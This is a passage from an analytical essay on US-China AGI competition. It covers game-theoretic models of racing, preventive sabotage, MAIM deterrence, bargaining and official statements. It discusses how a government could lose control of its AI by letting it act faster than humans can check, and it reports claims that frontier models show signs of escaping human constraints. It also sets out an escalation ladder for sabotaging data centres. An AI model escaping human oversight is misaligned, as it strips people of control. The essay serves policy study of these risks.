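He first argues that intelligence has limits in war because each side tries to be unpredictable. Suppose that a defender can guard only one of two roads and chooses by tossing a coin. An attacker that uses one road will meet the defender half the time, however intelligent the attacker is. When Germany defeated France in 1940, its plan succeeded partly because the Allies were slow to understand it, and a quicker response could have trapped the German army. AGI might have found the best plan available, but that plan would still have been a gamble.

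Real commanders choose less randomly than a coin toss would. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies could use AI to find American forces from patterns in how they operate. A much larger army could also advance along both roads and not have to guess. Weisiger's argument therefore works best when the two sides are close in strength.

Speed has limits too. Drones have transformed the war in Ukraine, but both sides have answered them with jamming and netting. A weapon that gives one side a big advantage becomes the other side's main target, so even an army run by AGI would keep losing equipment and could fight only as fast as its factories replaced it. Aschenbrenner's robot factories would remove much of this constraint. Much of the disagreement with him is therefore about how soon AI will transform industry, rather than how clever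 it will be on the battlefield.

Weisiger also expects politics to limit what a victory achieves. The United States had enough military power in Iraq and Afghanistan but could not impose the governments it wanted. People might resist an occupier more if they suspected that AI had written its messages. He doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would settle everyday disputes in its owner's favour. He thinks the military pursuit of AI will be destabilising only if leaders expect more immediate effects than he does.

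AGI could also weaken the state that builds it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, sets out five mechanisms through which the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI develops, including loss of control. It doesn't assume that AGI automatically brings dominance. People who argue for a last period usually count only the gains. A country could lead in AI research and still lose influence if allies feared its power and moved away, or if job losses divided its own people.

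### Whether leaders would use the advantage

Leaders who had a decisive weapon might decline to use it. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders after 1945 thought the public would not accept an unprovoked nuclear attack, and that they did not want another war or to look like the aggressor. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) studied four later nuclear crises and concluded that the leaders involved found superiority irrelevant at best, and at worst a source of dangerous pressure. They argue against expanding the American arsenal, and Kroenig is one of their main targets, but the reluctance they describe fits how American leaders behaved when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

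No political leader would follow a machine's advice on a nuclear launch against their own judgement, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. That makes a sudden attack prompted by an AI's recommendation less likely, though it would not stop a leader who already wanted to attack.

A rival can't rely on this reluctance, because a new president may think differently. But lasting control also requires successive governments to keep paying for enforcement and threatening war over violations, which a democracy might find harder than winning. The victors of 1918 stopped enforcing the peace terms on Germany within a generation, although they had lost millions of men in the war.

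### Whether the winner would control its AI

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* points out that superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, would act on its own. The country that built it could therefore lose control of it, as Katzke and Futerman also warn.

A short lead makes this danger worse. To finish the whole chain before the rival catches up, the leader would have to let AI design weapons, run factories and plan operations faster than people could check its work. Requiring human approval at every stage would be safer, but the rival might catch up first. The choice would be easier for a leader with years to spare, but neither country has a lead that long.

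Even a small risk of losing control of its AI can change a government's decision. If the prize is again 10 points a round and racing brings a 30 per cent chance of lasting control, the government would race, because that chance is above the 20 per cent limit. But suppose it might instead lose control of its AI and get −20 a round from then on, as with the ruinous defeat in the earlier example. If the chance of this is above about 4.4 per cent, the government does better by holding back. This assumes that holding back is safe. If the government expects its rival to build the same AI anyway, it may face much the same danger without any chance of the prize.

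## The weaker side's last chance to act

A follower can face a last period earlier than the leader does. The follower may lose its chance to stop the leader's AI project long before the leader gains dominance, perhaps because the leader has moved its data centres underground or spread its training across too many sites. A government that sees this coming has a reason for preventive action, meaning attack or sabotage now because it expects to be weaker later. Once that chance has passed, it may still have nuclear weapons, but it could no longer keep the leader from growing stronger.

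### Why a promise of later generosity fails

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there should always be a peaceful deal that both prefer. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that governments sometimes fight anyway, partly because they can't bind themselves to keep the deal. In his view this inability, rather than a shift in power itself, causes preventive war, because a declining state that could rely on its rival's promises would have no need to fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, added that if the shift is large and rapid enough, the rising side is certain to want to break its promise. The declining side foresees this and fights while it is still strong.

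Suppose two governments divide 10 points a round. A war would give the winner all 10 for good but destroy 1 point a round for each side. Today each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so war is worth an average of 4 points a round to each, and both would do better with an even split. But from the next round, the leader's new AI system will cut the follower's chance of winning to 10 per cent. War will then be worth nothing to the follower, so the leader will be able to keep all 10 points.

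The leader could try to prevent an attack by giving the follower all 10 of this round's points. With a discount factor of 0.9, 10 points now and nothing later would average 1 point a round for the follower, compared with 4 from war. After the shift, the leader would give up at most 2 points a round to avoid fighting. Even if it always gave that much, the follower would average only 2.8 points a round, including this round's 10. The follower therefore attacks. Both sides would have done better with 5 points a round each, but nobody could hold the leader to that promise.

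The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the follower's chance of winning fell by six percentage points a round, it would take seven rounds to reach 10 per cent, and the leader could prevent war throughout by giving the follower 9.4 points in the first round, 8.8 in the second and less each round after that. A sudden jump in AI is therefore more dangerous than slow economic growth that shifts the odds by the same amount.

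War in this example also does little damage. If it took more than 4 points a round from the follower, the follower would accept even the sudden decline if it got all 10 points now. A nuclear war would do far more damage than that, so a follower that wanted to act would look for a less destructive option, such as sabotage. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* still concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state builds superintelligence, mainly because of the commitment problem.

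In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney considers how the United States could bind itself. Its AI's rules could forbid the system to help overthrow foreign governments and require it to block any attempt to build a system without that rule. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit, and China would also need some way to check the rule. A more modest reassurance is that a dominant United States might decide that crushing China wasn't worth it, especially if a few Chinese nuclear weapons survived.

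### What the follower has to believe

The follower's choice about sabotage depends on four beliefs: that the coming shift is large, that it will last, that it is visible in advance, and that sabotage can stop it. The payoffs of the original dilemma show how these fit together. Mutual restraint brings the follower 3 points a round, and sabotage ends restraint for good, which leaves both sides with 1. Let p be the chance that the leader's project, left alone, brings the follower permanent defeat, and s the chance that sabotage stops the project for good. If defeat is worth −D points a round, sabotage is worthwhile when

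p > 2 / (2 + s(1 + D)).

| Chance that sabotage works (s) | p needed if defeat brings 0 a round | p needed if defeat brings −20 a round |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 89% | 28% |
| 50% | 80% | 16% |
| 75% | 73% | 11% |

A follower that expects a bearable defeat needs to be nearly sure of defeat before it attacks, while one that expects conquest or the fall of its regime may attack when the chance of defeat is only one in six. These payoffs include no reward for winning the race itself, so the follower can attack without wanting to dominate anyone.

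Sabotage usually only delays a project, which is worth less to the weaker side than stopping it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a guaranteed five-round delay is worth as much as a 41 per cent chance of stopping the project permanently. The weaker side also has less reason to act if defeat would last only a few years, so the speed of diffusion matters to it as well as to the leader.

Burdette and Demelash (2025) analysed similar conditions in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper. In passages from the revised version quoted by the newsletter Import AI, they list the expected shift in power, how well preventive action would work, its downsides, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. They consider an attack most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military power and a lasting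 advantage for whoever gets it first.

Leaders can hold these beliefs whether or not they are true, as Karl Mueller of RAND points out in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He advises the United States not to oversell AGI's military potential while it is ahead, though AI companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate that potential to attract investors. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND policy exercises about rival AGI projects. Participants who thought AGI would favour whoever got it first recommended a more aggressive American response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures.

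China's leaders may not hold these beliefs. Mueller suggests that they might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use. A government with that plan would want to spy on American laboratories rather than sabotage them, because sabotage would damage the research it hoped to copy. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company.

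### Attacking a project that may not exist

In the models of Fearon and Powell, the shift in power happens without either side choosing it, as it might through economic growth. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, observe that economic shifts this large and rapid are very rare. They had argued in 2014 that most such shifts come from a government's decision to arm. A rival can deter that decision by threatening to attack. If the rival could see every such decision clearly, the threat would work, and neither the shift nor the war would happen. The risk of war comes from arms programmes that the rival might fail to detect.

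Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival has a secret project that will bring it ruinous defeat, scored at −20 points a round. Its spies would find such a project 60 per cent of the time but have found nothing, so the chance that it exists falls to about 15 per cent. According to the table, the government should hold back if sabotage works half the time but attack if it works three-quarters of the time. In the second case, there is about an 85 per cent chance that the rival it attacks has no such project. Debs and Monteiro likewise concluded that more effective preventive attacks are more likely to fall on states that aren't arming. Their main case was the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to remove weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

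AI research is harder to see than a nuclear programme in some ways. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues, in the same collection as Mueller, that this long period of uncertainty is more dangerous than AGI itself, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Her argument depends on the transparency, because a fast race in secret would give a follower less time to learn what was happening and more reason to assume the worst.

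### The threat of sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues think the follower's fear could keep the peace. They expect states to disable a rival's superintelligence project before it is finished, because the project would endanger them whether the rival controlled the system or lost control of it. If every government knows this, none can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists.

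They describe a ladder of possible attacks that starts with espionage and then moves to covert sabotage, such as an insider or hacker spoiling a training run. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres and their power plants, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They doubt that a leader could protect itself. An underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

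If they are right, sabotage protects restraint by making the prize harder to win. With the earlier prize of 10 points a round, restraint holds as long as the chance of winning the prize stays below about 20 per cent. If an undisturbed race would succeed 30 per cent of the time, the rival would need to stop only a little over a third of attempts. With a prize of 100 points, it would need to stop about 94 per cent of them.

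Hendrycks and colleagues accept that governments would have to maintain this balance. They want rivals to agree on what each step of the ladder means, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary AI services. They also want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

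### How the threat could fail

Delaney divides the argument into three steps and estimates the chance of each, assuming the earlier steps hold. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three steps hold. On the same estimates, there is about a 17 per cent chance that China carries out the sabotage and the United States refuses to back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to war.

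One objection Delaney lists is that there is no clear red line. A nuclear attack is obvious, but the United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a crisis. Delaney replies that vague lines can also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably send more of them into NATO airspace if it knew they would never be shot down. China could also begin with small attacks to show where its limits were. It would still have to decide how far it could let the United States advance before acting.

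MAIM is also weak because it relies on China foreseeing that it could lose. Delaney notes that doubts about whether today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence seem more common among influential people in China than in the United States. Chinese spies might follow American progress closely and still misjudge its consequences, and a sudden breakthrough could leave China no time to react. MAIM would then fail to deter, because the American government would see that China didn't expect to lose.

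The sabotage might not work. The United States could continue its work in hardened sites or train a model across many data centres. Computing power is currently concentrated enough to be vulnerable, but *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critique by a RAND researcher, warns that an attacker might face hundreds of targets. It also objects that a government expecting an attack has a reason to race as far as possible before it happens. It recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats.

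The threat of retaliation in kind may not protect the leader either. Mueller compares a state that is losing the race to a chess player who gladly trades a rook for the opponent's queen. If China had little hope of winning, it might accept losing its own best data centres to cripple America's. To deter it, the United States would have to threaten something worse, and China might not believe that threat if its attack were small or hard to trace.

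### Whether sabotage lengthens or shortens the game

If sabotage will work as well next year as it does now, the follower can wait. It will still be able to stop a bid for dominance later, and the leader knows this, so neither side has reached a last period. Waiting also gives the follower time to find out whether the danger is real.

The situation changes if the leader is making its projects harder to stop. Suppose the follower sees a 20 per cent chance of a ruinous defeat, and sabotage would work 75 per cent of the time this year but only 25 per cent next year. The table's threshold for sabotage is 11 per cent at the higher success rate and 28 per cent at the lower one, so sabotage is worthwhile now but won't be next year. Work meant to protect the leader later may therefore provoke an attack now. The leader has reason to do this work quickly and in secret, so the follower can take less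 reassurance from spies who find nothing.

The weaker side can act early without attacking. The Lowy Institute essay warns that a country might launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI just to stop its rival from deploying one first. A follower without a good way to sabotage the leader might be tempted to do this.

Burdette and Demelash consider a preventive war unlikely in absolute terms, but they think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This fits Fearon's theory because the two sides can switch roles. While the leader is still approaching AGI, it is the rising side and benefits from peace. Once it has AGI and its rival is only months behind, its advantage is about to shrink, and it may see its own last chance to act. The leader would also know what its system could do, which the follower had only been able to guess. The follower's fear of this attack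 gives it another reason to act before the leader finishes.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to get through the transition whoever is ahead. The country would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter new weapons that AI might give its rivals. The strategy does not try to win the race or slow it. A country that expects to survive coming second has less reason to race or to attack a leader.

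Rideout conflicts with MAIM over data centres, since MAIM needs them to stay vulnerable. If the United States protected its AI industry so that sabotage worked 25 per cent of the time instead of 50, China would need to see a 28 per cent chance of ruinous defeat before it attacked, up from 16. But China might attack while that work was under way. The other half of the strategy, building defences that limit the harm from defeat, carries less of this risk, and China could adopt it too. If better defences made defeat worth −5 points a round to China instead of −20, China would need to see a 40 per cent chance of defeat before it attacked, even if American data centres stayed as vulnerable as before. China's submarines and mobile launchers already provide some of this protection.

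### Restraint that leaves one side in second place

An agreement to slow down could keep the weaker side from facing a last chance to act, but its terms might create the same problem. American proposals often promise that the United States would stay ahead. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) makes the promise in its title and adds that Washington must ensure that China slows down too. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times China's computing power for AI, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI improves, that computing power can do the work of more researchers and other workers. This may reassure Washington, but it gives Beijing reason to think China could fall further behind during a slowdown.

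*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a slower pace that leaves it permanently second. Suppose a race has a 40 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both countries with nothing. If there is no catastrophe, one country wins 10 points a round, with a 30 per cent chance that it is China. The race is then worth 4.2 points a round to the United States and 1.8 to China. A safe agreement that shares 10 points a round can give both countries more than the race would, but China will reject any share below 1.8.

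An agreement that starts with a fair division can still fail. If China gets 3 points a round but expects the United States to be strong enough to take them away after five rounds, the agreement is worth an average of only 1.2 points a round to China, less than the race. China would refuse to sign, or leave while it still had a chance of catching up. Powell found the same mechanism in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Computing power also affects future bargaining power, so a limit on it that looks equal today can determine which side sets the terms later.

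Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" (holding back China's AI progress) to get an agreement that binds both countries. In the example, if throttling cut China's chance of winning the race from 30 to 15 per cent, the race would be worth only 0.9 points a round to China, which would then accept a smaller share. The United States could offer to stop throttling in return for Chinese restraint. But throttling itself shifts power, and if China expects the throttling to tighten until China can no longer compete, the threat may bring forward the sabotage that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

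Some Chinese officials or advisers may already distrust the Cold War precedent. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American describes telling a counterpart in Beijing that the superpowers took more than a decade to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". One remark is little evidence of policy, but it expresses the follower's worry that it could keep an agreement and still lose.

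What China gets in return must therefore keep its value after the balance of power changes. Mueller notes that rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. Regular deliveries of advanced chips would suit Washington in this respect, because it could stop them if China cheated. But Beijing would worry that Washington could also stop them once it no longer needed Chinese restraint. Chip factories in China would be harder to take back, though they would also help China if it left the agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a joint off-switch for AI projects, which would let China stop an American bid for dominance without an attack. The United States would have to accept that China might use the switch for other reasons.

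## What the two governments appear to believe

Leaders in Washington and Beijing seldom explain how they expect AI to change the balance of power between them. Outsiders have to infer their expectations from speeches, official strategies, budgets, export controls and their behavior in talks.

### Why the evidence can mislead

Officials choose their words for an audience. In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, warned that nothing else would matter if China won the AI race. He was answering a question about local opposition to data centres, according to *贝森特：如果美国AI输给中国，其他一切都白搭了* (2026), a report on the Chinese-Canadian news site 华侨网. He may have believed it, but he also had a reason to make the stakes sound as high as possible.

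Official strategies pass through many offices, so the final text can be a compromise that matches nobody's view. Companies pay for most American data centres, so the spending is better evidence of what investors believe than of what the president believes. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, notes that China is far behind in computing power and data centres. But China has trouble getting advanced chips, so its smaller build-up doesn't show that its leaders expect less from AI.

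Chip export restrictions and talks are both ambiguous evidence of what a government believes. A government might restrict exports because it expects a permanent win, because it wants to keep good chips out of a rival's weapons, or because it wants something to trade away later. It may join talks because it expects a long future with its rival, or because it wants to find out how far the rival's AI has advanced. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former American officials' argument that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

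A government's action is informative about its beliefs only if a government with the opposite belief would probably have acted differently. Suppose an observer initially sees a 30 per cent chance that Washington expects a permanent win. A government that expected one might give an alarming speech 90 per cent of the time, but one that expected only ordinary competition might give the same speech 60 per cent of the time, to win support for data centres. The speech should raise the observer's estimate only from 30 to 39 per cent. Suppose the government next sells advanced chips to its rival, which it would do 20 per cent of the time if it expected a permanent win and 60 per cent of the time if it didn't. The estimate should then fall to about 18 per cent.

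Leaders can also act on a belief they think is probably false. Suppose racing gives a government a 30 per cent chance of winning a permanent prize, if one exists. With the earlier payoffs, the government would race for a prize of 10 points a round only if it were about two-thirds sure the prize existed. For a prize of 100 points a round, it would need to be only 6 per cent sure. Scattered hints of the belief in official speeches therefore deserve attention, even if most officials doubt it.

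### Washington: the president and his strategy

President Trump talks about AI as a race with one winner. In September 2026 he said that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and should not share what it had. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he has also said beating China is the main thing that matters in the race. He might talk this way if he expected a permanent win, but he could say the same of steel or shipbuilding, and a large lead today can shrink.

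The AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration's main strategy, says that whoever has the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It compares the contest to the space race, and the United States kept negotiating arms limits with the Soviet Union for two decades after putting the first people on the moon. The plan's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged" American dominance in technology sounds like a permanent win, but much of the plan concerns things that any industrial competitor would want, such as faster building permits, more electricity and sales of American AI to allies.

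In January 2026 the president's Council of Economic Advisers published a paper that compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, when the first countries to industrialise pulled far ahead of the rest in what economic historians call the Great Divergence. The comparison comes closer than the Action Plan to the idea of outgrowing a rival. But the Great Divergence took generations, and Japan and later China closed much of the gap, so an economist could accept the comparison and still expect China to catch up.

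### Washington: the Treasury and the science adviser

Bessent, who describes himself as one of the main people running American AI policy, has come closest to describing a last period. At a Breitbart event on 8 September, he said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). He added that nothing else would matter if China were to "pull away" in AI. Breitbart's own headline had "pull ahead", which could mean a lead of only a month, whereas "pull away" suggests a lead that keeps growing.

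In the longer account from 华侨网, Bessent said the $1.5 trillion American defence budget and the planned missile shield would no longer matter, which implies that a Chinese lead in AI could cancel out American military power. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, one of a dozen specialists Thompson consulted, attributes a stronger view to Bessent than the quotations in the news reports do. In his paraphrase, Bessent expects a Chinese superintelligence to destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave the United States permanently subservient.

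Bessent was describing a Chinese victory. He could believe that it would be final without believing the same of an American one, for instance because he expects the United States to use its lead less ruthlessly. In the earlier model of a race as a lottery, such a belief means that losing is worse, but not that the prize for winning is larger. A government that holds this belief might do better under a reliable agreement than in a race.

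His earlier remarks fit ordinary competition more easily. In June he told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest AI risk was China getting ahead, as Seth reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was in front, and that the United States therefore had to keep its lead, according to *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网. On that view, a lead is useful because it gets China to negotiate, and the two governments will go on bargaining.

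In a spring 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). If he worries about theft on that scale, he must think China could keep up by copying. He may still believe that winning the AI race would bring a permanent advantage, but he can't think the American lead will last without protection.

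### Washington: chips and Congress

The chip controls made under President Biden are the clearest sign that American policy once rested on belief in a permanent win. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* traces the tighter controls of 2023 and a broader rule of January 2025 to the reasoning that if the United States could delay China's chips by a few years, American companies would reach superintelligence first and give the country a permanent and decisive advantage. This is an outside analyst's account of the motive, and officials at the time also gave narrower military reasons.

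Trump's policy has been less consistent. He repealed the January 2025 rule in May 2025 and later let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful chip though not its best. In November 2026, his government tightened the limits on advanced chips again. If leaders were sure that computing power would decide a permanent win, they would probably not sell the H200 at any price. They might sell it if they wanted to keep China dependent on American suppliers, or if they cared more about the revenue.

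Several bills in Congress would further restrict chip sales. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips end up. The GAIN AI Act would make chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block sales to China. Legislators could support all of these to protect American industry or to keep chips from the Chinese army. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a different kind of bill, which would create an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI for dangers it might pose to the country that builds it, including loss of control.

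The advisory commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024 was more ambitious, but it doesn't make policy. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which cites the commission's advice, warns that superintelligence could give whoever controls it "an unmatched strategic advantage". The report attributes this belief to private laboratories and says they might be right.

### Company leaders and their critics

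The idea of a decisive advantage is more common among American company leaders and former officials than in government documents. Dario Amodei, who wrote of "robust military superiority" in 2024, called in September 2026 for developers to "pace the frontier", or slow the advance of the most capable models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke called the phrase "incredibly hollow" in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026).

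Thompson often hears people in and around the industry argue that the United States should slow down before someone builds a machine that escapes human control, but only if China slows down too. They expect China to refuse, so they conclude that the United States must keep going. They assume that coming second would be intolerable, but don't explain how a better model would let China dominate a nuclear power.

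Sheehan accepts that the American companies may be in a prisoner's dilemma with China, but he doubts that superintelligence would give either country a decisive strategic advantage. He reports that specialists in nuclear security find the idea very hard to accept. His doubt fits the evidence that nuclear forces would probably survive any attack possible with present technology.

Some former officials take the danger of a Chinese lead seriously enough to consider force. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report by a former national security adviser from the Obama years who wants the United States to start preparing for attacks on Chinese data centres. The report doesn't represent government policy, but Chinese intelligence officers can read it and may not be sure how many serving officials agree.

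Most of the American evidence would look the same if Washington expected a long rivalry with China over industry and weapons. Governments have often described such rivalries as races they had to win. Only Bessent's remarks in September and the reasoning behind the Biden controls point specifically to an outcome the loser could never reverse.

### Beijing: using AI and keeping it under control

China's main AI policy is the AI Plus plan, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued in August 2025. The plan's deadlines are for the use of AI. Officials want adoption of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and they want AI throughout the economy and society by 2035. A country can benefit from widespread use of AI even if another country invents the best models.

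Sheehan told Thompson that Xi Jinping sees AI as useful to a huge number of industries. He also said that China's leaders now care about AI far more than any other technology, so their emphasis on practical uses doesn't mean they think it unimportant. In his view, Americans fit every new result into a story that ends in AGI, while China's leaders judge each result without that ending in mind. An expert interviewed on the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are* similarly contrasts China's approach with the American pursuit of "some kind of almost machine god".

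Different parts of the Chinese state stress different dangers. In September 2026 China published the third version of its AI safety framework, which names both loss of control and misuse by malicious people. Nicolas Miailhe, a French specialist in AI governance, welcomed it in an interview for 澎湃新闻's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026). On 3 November the national planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. This work makes most sense if the government expects to manage AI for a long time, though it might do the same even if it expected its present laws and rivalries to become irrelevant within a couple of years.

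Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, worries most about political risks. In a September essay, he listed six AI risks, beginning with threats to China's political system and ideology (Martin, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, 2026). He also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, though he didn't accuse anyone of using them against China. His essay doesn't mention human extinction (Thorbecke, *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, 2026).

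Chen's warning is the best evidence that a senior Chinese official fears American AI in particular. He was writing about vulnerable infrastructure, and defenders can repair software once they find the flaws. Nothing in the reported passages suggests that he expects the United States to gain permanent control. But an official who thinks rivals can find many weaknesses quickly also has reason to worry about the networks that carry China's military orders.

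### The *Qiushi* essay

The Communist Party's press had discussed superintelligence well before the autumn. In January 2026 *People's Daily* printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (彭 and 曾, 2026), a conversation between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. On 16 November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay by Qing Yuan on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide.

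Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people don't expect and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also warned that military AI shortens the time for decisions, that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict, and that no country can manage such risks alone because they cross borders.

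In this essay, the threshold is a danger to everyone, and Qing Yuan never suggests that the first country to reach it will dominate the others. This view fits models in which fear of catastrophe supports restraint better than it fits models in which a prize undermines restraint.

Much of the rest concerns inequality between countries. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. Qing also accuses unnamed countries, clearly including the United States, of damaging trust between the major powers with repeated export controls. The essay calls for help for poorer countries so that AI doesn't create a new historic injustice. It expresses a fear of lasting disadvantage, but the remedies it proposes, computing power and training, would be useless against a rival that had already won for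 good.

Readers disagree about how much authority the essay has. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Sheehan considers its language on existential risk the strongest he has seen in a publication this authoritative. Others may read it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. The translation is also uncertain, since some Chinese readers take the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

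Part of the essay matches what Xi says. Qing Yuan builds on Xi's speech at a Shanghai AI conference in July and asks governments to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Three days after the essay's publication, Xi made the same request to Trump, in the same Chinese words, according to the official report by 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*. That report contains nothing about an intelligence explosion or human survival. Human control is therefore official policy, but the essay's more alarming passages have only the journal's backing.

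Qing Yuan doesn't ask anyone to slow down. According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), China's government has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. A government can take the danger seriously and still suspect the motives of a country that proposes a pause while it is ahead.

### Chinese laboratories and self-improving AI

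Chinese laboratory leaders sound more like their American counterparts than Chinese officials do. Thompson reports that a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 showed that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is committed to building AGI. According to jacquesthibs, the company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

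Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most observers think, though he called himself an outlier. He thinks they see themselves as fast followers who can build on American safety and security work. A company with that plan doesn't expect that the first country to reach AGI will shut everyone else out.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to come gradually, through robots that learn from the physical world. Americans are more likely to expect software that rapidly improves itself. She suggests that each country imagines the kind of progress its own strengths would bring, since China makes robots and the United States has the chips. If she is right, the two sides may also disagree about what a threshold would look like. China might not recognise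 an American software breakthrough as the event that changes the balance, and the United States might overlook a robotics breakthrough in a Chinese factory.

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to encounter the dangers that American companies describe. Thorbecke reports that he suggested Chinese developers might need to speed up. His remark suggests one reason Beijing might take these dangers less seriously than Washington does, and it implies that Chinese opinion could change quickly if Chinese models began to show them too.

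### Whether Beijing fears an American win

There is little public evidence of such a fear. Asia Times reported that when the two governments were planning their talks in July, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected more American restrictions but thought these would only push Chinese firms to become self-sufficient. In September the essayist Zhou Li wrote in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026) that the gap between American and Chinese models was still narrowing, and described AI as first of all a tool.

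A government that was losing would probably encourage the same optimism, so the optimism proves little. China's nuclear expansion is better evidence because it costs more. It suggests that Beijing fears losing its ability to retaliate, but the build-up began years before anyone had AI that could help disarm a rival, and missile defence alone would give China reason to continue it.

Bessent says China entered the talks because it is behind, while the Chinese commentators say America did because it is losing its lead. If both sides are sincere, each expects to gain by waiting, so neither has the weaker side's reason to attack early. The danger would come if new evidence convinced one of them that it had been wrong.

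### The talks of 2026

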